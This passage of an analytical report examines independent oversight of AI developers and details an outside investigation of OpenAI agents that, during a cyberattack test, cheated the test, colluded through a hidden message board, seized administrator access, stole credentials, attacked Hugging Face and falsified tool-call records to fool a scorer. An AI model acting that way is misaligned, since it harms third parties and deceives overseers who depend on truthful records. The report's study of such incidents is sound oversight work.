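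Secrecy is the other reason to let assessors work on a developer's premises. A stolen copy of a frontier model could do great harm, and a small nonprofit is an easier target than a large company. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one, and systematically probed its public infrastructure in the other. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators who use Anthropic's hardware don't have to move its secrets to another network.

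The best-known warning against relying on assessors paid by their clients comes from financial auditing. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron went bankrupt in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards. The people who relied on the accounts had had little reason to suspect them, since Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms.

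Concern for reputation is a weaker safeguard of paid assessors' honesty than their defenders often claim, because a bad assessor's reputation suffers only after people discover the error. In AI, discovering it could take years, and the redactions that protect trade secrets would make it harder.

The United States responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, gave independent board members the job of hiring the auditor, and created a public body to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay for their own audits, which legislators evidently thought tolerable if managers did not choose the auditor, the auditor had little else to sell to the company, and an inspector checked the auditor's work.

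By that standard, the consulting business is a more serious flaw in Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture than the fee. Financial auditors also have detailed rules on what to examine and how to report it. Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluators have no such standards yet, which makes it hard to show that an evaluator has been lax.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The law protects those supervisors' independence, so a bank can't end its supervision because it dislikes a finding. But Anthropic granted METR's access voluntarily and could withdraw it after one damaging report. Anthropic would lose public trust if it did, which is a real deterrent, but a company facing a serious scandal might accept that loss.

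Anthropic thinks that funding should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. Either would reduce the pressure on an assessor to please a particular client. Independent funding wouldn't be enough, though, because METR already covers its own costs at Anthropic and still depends on the company for desks, data and an invitation. To remove that dependence, a law would have to give assessors the right to enter and to publish, and protect employees who speak to them. Public funding would also bring in the government's own interests, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome an unfavourable report any more than a developer does.

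## A worked case: the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, describes what OpenAI's agents did during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked on it at OpenAI's offices. They published it on 26 August and explained in unusual detail where they could be wrong, so readers can check how independent of OpenAI their evidence, judgement and interests were.

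The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret code, called a flag, to prove it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave notes for one another in a shared service for installing software, and about 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. On 9 July some of them began looking for a way into Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually joined the attack, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI reports that they reached Hugging Face's production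 systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

### Evidence that OpenAI supplied

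The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could ask for data, and OpenAI decided what to hand over. Their final analysis used a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the raw reasoning of one agent. The copy of the message board had 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

The investigators started with much less. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts on their first visit, at the end of July, and about 200 more later. It had selected these by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to find attackers, but it misses any agent whose part in the attack didn't match the indicators. Nobody could tell from these transcripts how many agents the search had missed.

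The investigators used the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random, excluding fragments of files, and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. Complete transcripts would contain a matching action for every message, while transcripts missing half of the activity would contain one for only about half of the messages.

On the second visit, in early August, 15 of the 100 sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then tried to trace about 300 messages about the attack and succeeded with 25% of them. This suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so a report based on them alone could have missed most of what happened.

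METR had asked for a fuller set on 3 August, while offering to go ahead without it. OpenAI had chosen to go ahead, because collecting the data would take much longer. After the tracing exposed the gap, OpenAI collected 1,196 transcripts with a much simpler search. It took every ExploitGym run by the two models involved, between 7 and 13 July, that mentioned the board's location. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and tried again:

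- For 93 messages, they found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message.
- For six, they found the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's computer had wiped part of it.
- For one, they found no author.

The investigators concluded that the agents in this set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one untraced message in 100 is compatible with a true gap of almost 5%, by the same calculation as for planted faults. The set contains a little over 90% of what those agents did, because some stretches were lost. A separate estimate, based on how often the computers reset, put the loss from resets at 3 to 4%, which is consistent with that figure.

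Tracing also makes it harder for a developer to hide something. To hold back an agent's transcript undetected, OpenAI would also have had to remove that agent's messages, because otherwise they would have had no author. The method can't reveal agents that read the board without posting, or that communicated elsewhere. Some agents did use other channels. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the software service took place on this board, a figure the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully.

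The agents might also have altered the board. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator control of the computers that ran the service. The investigators saw agents try to delete or change messages, but never saw them succeed. They considered alteration unlikely but could not rule it out, because they had no transcripts from after 13 July, when it would have been easier.

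The order of events is less certain than the number of agents involved. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated those from moments when an agent saw a clock, and tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which confirmed that the method usually worked. But known times tend to cluster, and where there are few, an estimate could be hours off.

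### Records that the agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false records of tool calls. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their records, and looser criteria gave an estimate of about half. Judging by their reasoning, they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags they had calculated.

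All the falsified records that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more skilful ones. METR argues that this is unlikely, because agents that had progressed from crude tests to undetectable forgery would have left intermediate attempts behind. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on an imperfect search for those attempts. An early search for deception found none of the falsified tool calls. The later search that found the 96 cases missed others, including some by the agent that had started the message board, so 96 is a minimum.

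The falsified log entries most weaken claims about what one agent did at one moment, since these may depend on a single record. The estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board is less affected, because the board is a second record. A hash chain would not have helped, since the entries were already false when they were logged.

The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning. A search for attempts to manipulate it found none, and the agent that produced "SPOOFTEST" then wrote excitedly that the trick had worked. The investigators don't know why the agents left this evidence visible. They raise the possibility that the agents learned not to worry about a scorer reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train its models on it. If so, the precaution of keeping a monitor's verdict out of training helped the investigation.

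### One of the models involved as analyst

The three investigators could not have read all the material in their six days on site. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 30 years to read them all.

The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The rest ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to Sol.

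The analysis consisted mainly of twelve searches through all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, falsifying records or trying to warn a person. Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of others, sometimes went back to the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for some searches the investigators did not have time to read much of what the agents wrote.

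The investigators caught several mistakes in the agents' work. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain, and they think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the ones they found.

Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private repositories and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, it moved further from the right answer, suggesting that the first account might have been too harsh because other agents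 on the message board had approved the change.

The investigators also considered whether Sol had lied to them. They noticed no specific lie, but said they were not confident they would have detected one. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to protect those agents.

These weaknesses affect some conclusions much more than others. The size of the message board comes from counting entries, which a program can repeat. Findings that something rarely happened depend far more on Sol's judgement. The investigators report that agents seldom tried to deceive people, that only three to six considered alerting a person to the misconduct, and that none did so. An analyst that reads misconduct charitably would produce low numbers like these even if the true ones were higher. OpenAI's researchers also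 had the impression that deception was rare, but they work for the company whose models were under investigation.

METR gives no miss rate for the searches. The investigators could have estimated one by planting known misconduct in some transcripts, or by having people read a random sample of sections in which Sol had found nothing. A model from another developer could have provided a partly independent check, though models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Each of these steps would have taken time from a very short visit. The investigators say a similar study would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI help.

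### Terms agreed with OpenAI

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000, so the work still depended on OpenAI's help. At the investigators' request, OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, which they found very helpful for analysing so much data quickly.

OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct. The answer was yes, since ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. That answer is convenient for OpenAI,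 because a test is easier to replace than a model, but the evidence for it is good.

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. According to a statement at the start of the report, it removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but this protects them less than the right METR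 later obtained from Anthropic to dispute redactions.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

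This is a rare first-hand account of how needing access can influence an honest assessor, even one that takes no payment. Readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without that influence.

### What METR had said an investigation needs

METR had set out its own standard on 28 July, a day before its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

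Outside investigators would establish what the agents did and why, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's remedies would address it.

| What METR proposed in July | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
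| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, and a single transcript from before it |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |
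| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, in three visits, with drafting between them |

The August investigation therefore came close to METR's standard in establishing what the agents did, but fell far short in explaining why they did it. METR wrote in its proposal that narrower first investigations could give the public basic facts sooner. The August report is best judged as one of those, rather than as a substitute for the full investigation.

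### The critics' case and the investigators' reply

Critics object that OpenAI chose which part of the events outsiders could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agreed period formally began earlier, but nearly all the data came from that week.

Much of what matters fell outside the investigation's scope. According to OpenAI, agents were already leaving each other notes in the software service in May, and the main model was in training while this was possible. The habit may have begun that way, but the investigators could not study it. They also did not examine whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs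 that its models were escaping their test environments.

The critics also object that the investigators did not control their own text. OpenAI could delete passages, and could decline to invite METR again if it disliked the result. The critics think a report written on those terms should not be called independent, and that OpenAI should not get credit for commissioning an independent investigation. They would prefer something closer to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents under its own legal powers and doesn't need an airline's permission to publish.

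The investigators reply that OpenAI was forthcoming. It invited them back twice, gave them data that showed the weakness of its first selection, and made staff available while its own inquiry was still under way. They consider the investigation an excellent precedent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary published a day later, again lists the questions that the agreement excluded.

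The critics are right that the investigators' interests were not fully separate from OpenAI's, and the investigators nearly admit this in the footnote on incentives. But the terms allowed OpenAI only to remove facts from the report, so readers have more reason to worry about what it leaves out than to doubt what it states. If the investigators had refused those terms, as some critics think they should have, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what the agents did.

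### What the outside report added

OpenAI published its own 37-page technical report on the same day. That report is not completely independent of the outside assessment, because OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that the assessment would inform it. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI's report covers events that the outsiders could not examine, and some of them reflect badly on the company. On 27 June, a security tool flagged the agents' activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company blocked the routes they had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the agents set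 up the new board. A company has little reason to invent such failures, so its account of them is credible. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But no investigator with a right to publish checked whether there had been other warnings.

The METR and Redwood report's main contribution is an outside test of the evidence. OpenAI could have said that its first 285 transcripts covered the attack, and readers could not have known otherwise. The investigators showed that most of the activity was missing, and OpenAI confirmed this and produced a better set. The investigators discovered that some of the records were false only after they had that set. A developer could run the same tests on itself, but the public would have to trust it to publish an embarrassing result.

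The outside report also describes the agents' motives differently from OpenAI. OpenAI writes that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks, which suggests they were looking for the answers. The investigators had Sol analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It classed understanding or reaching the scorer as the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and the two motives often overlap.

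If the labels are roughly right, most of these agents could already calculate the test answers, and attacked another company to find out how to make their cheating look legitimate. This affects what OpenAI needs to fix, because storing the answers securely would only stop agents trying to steal them.
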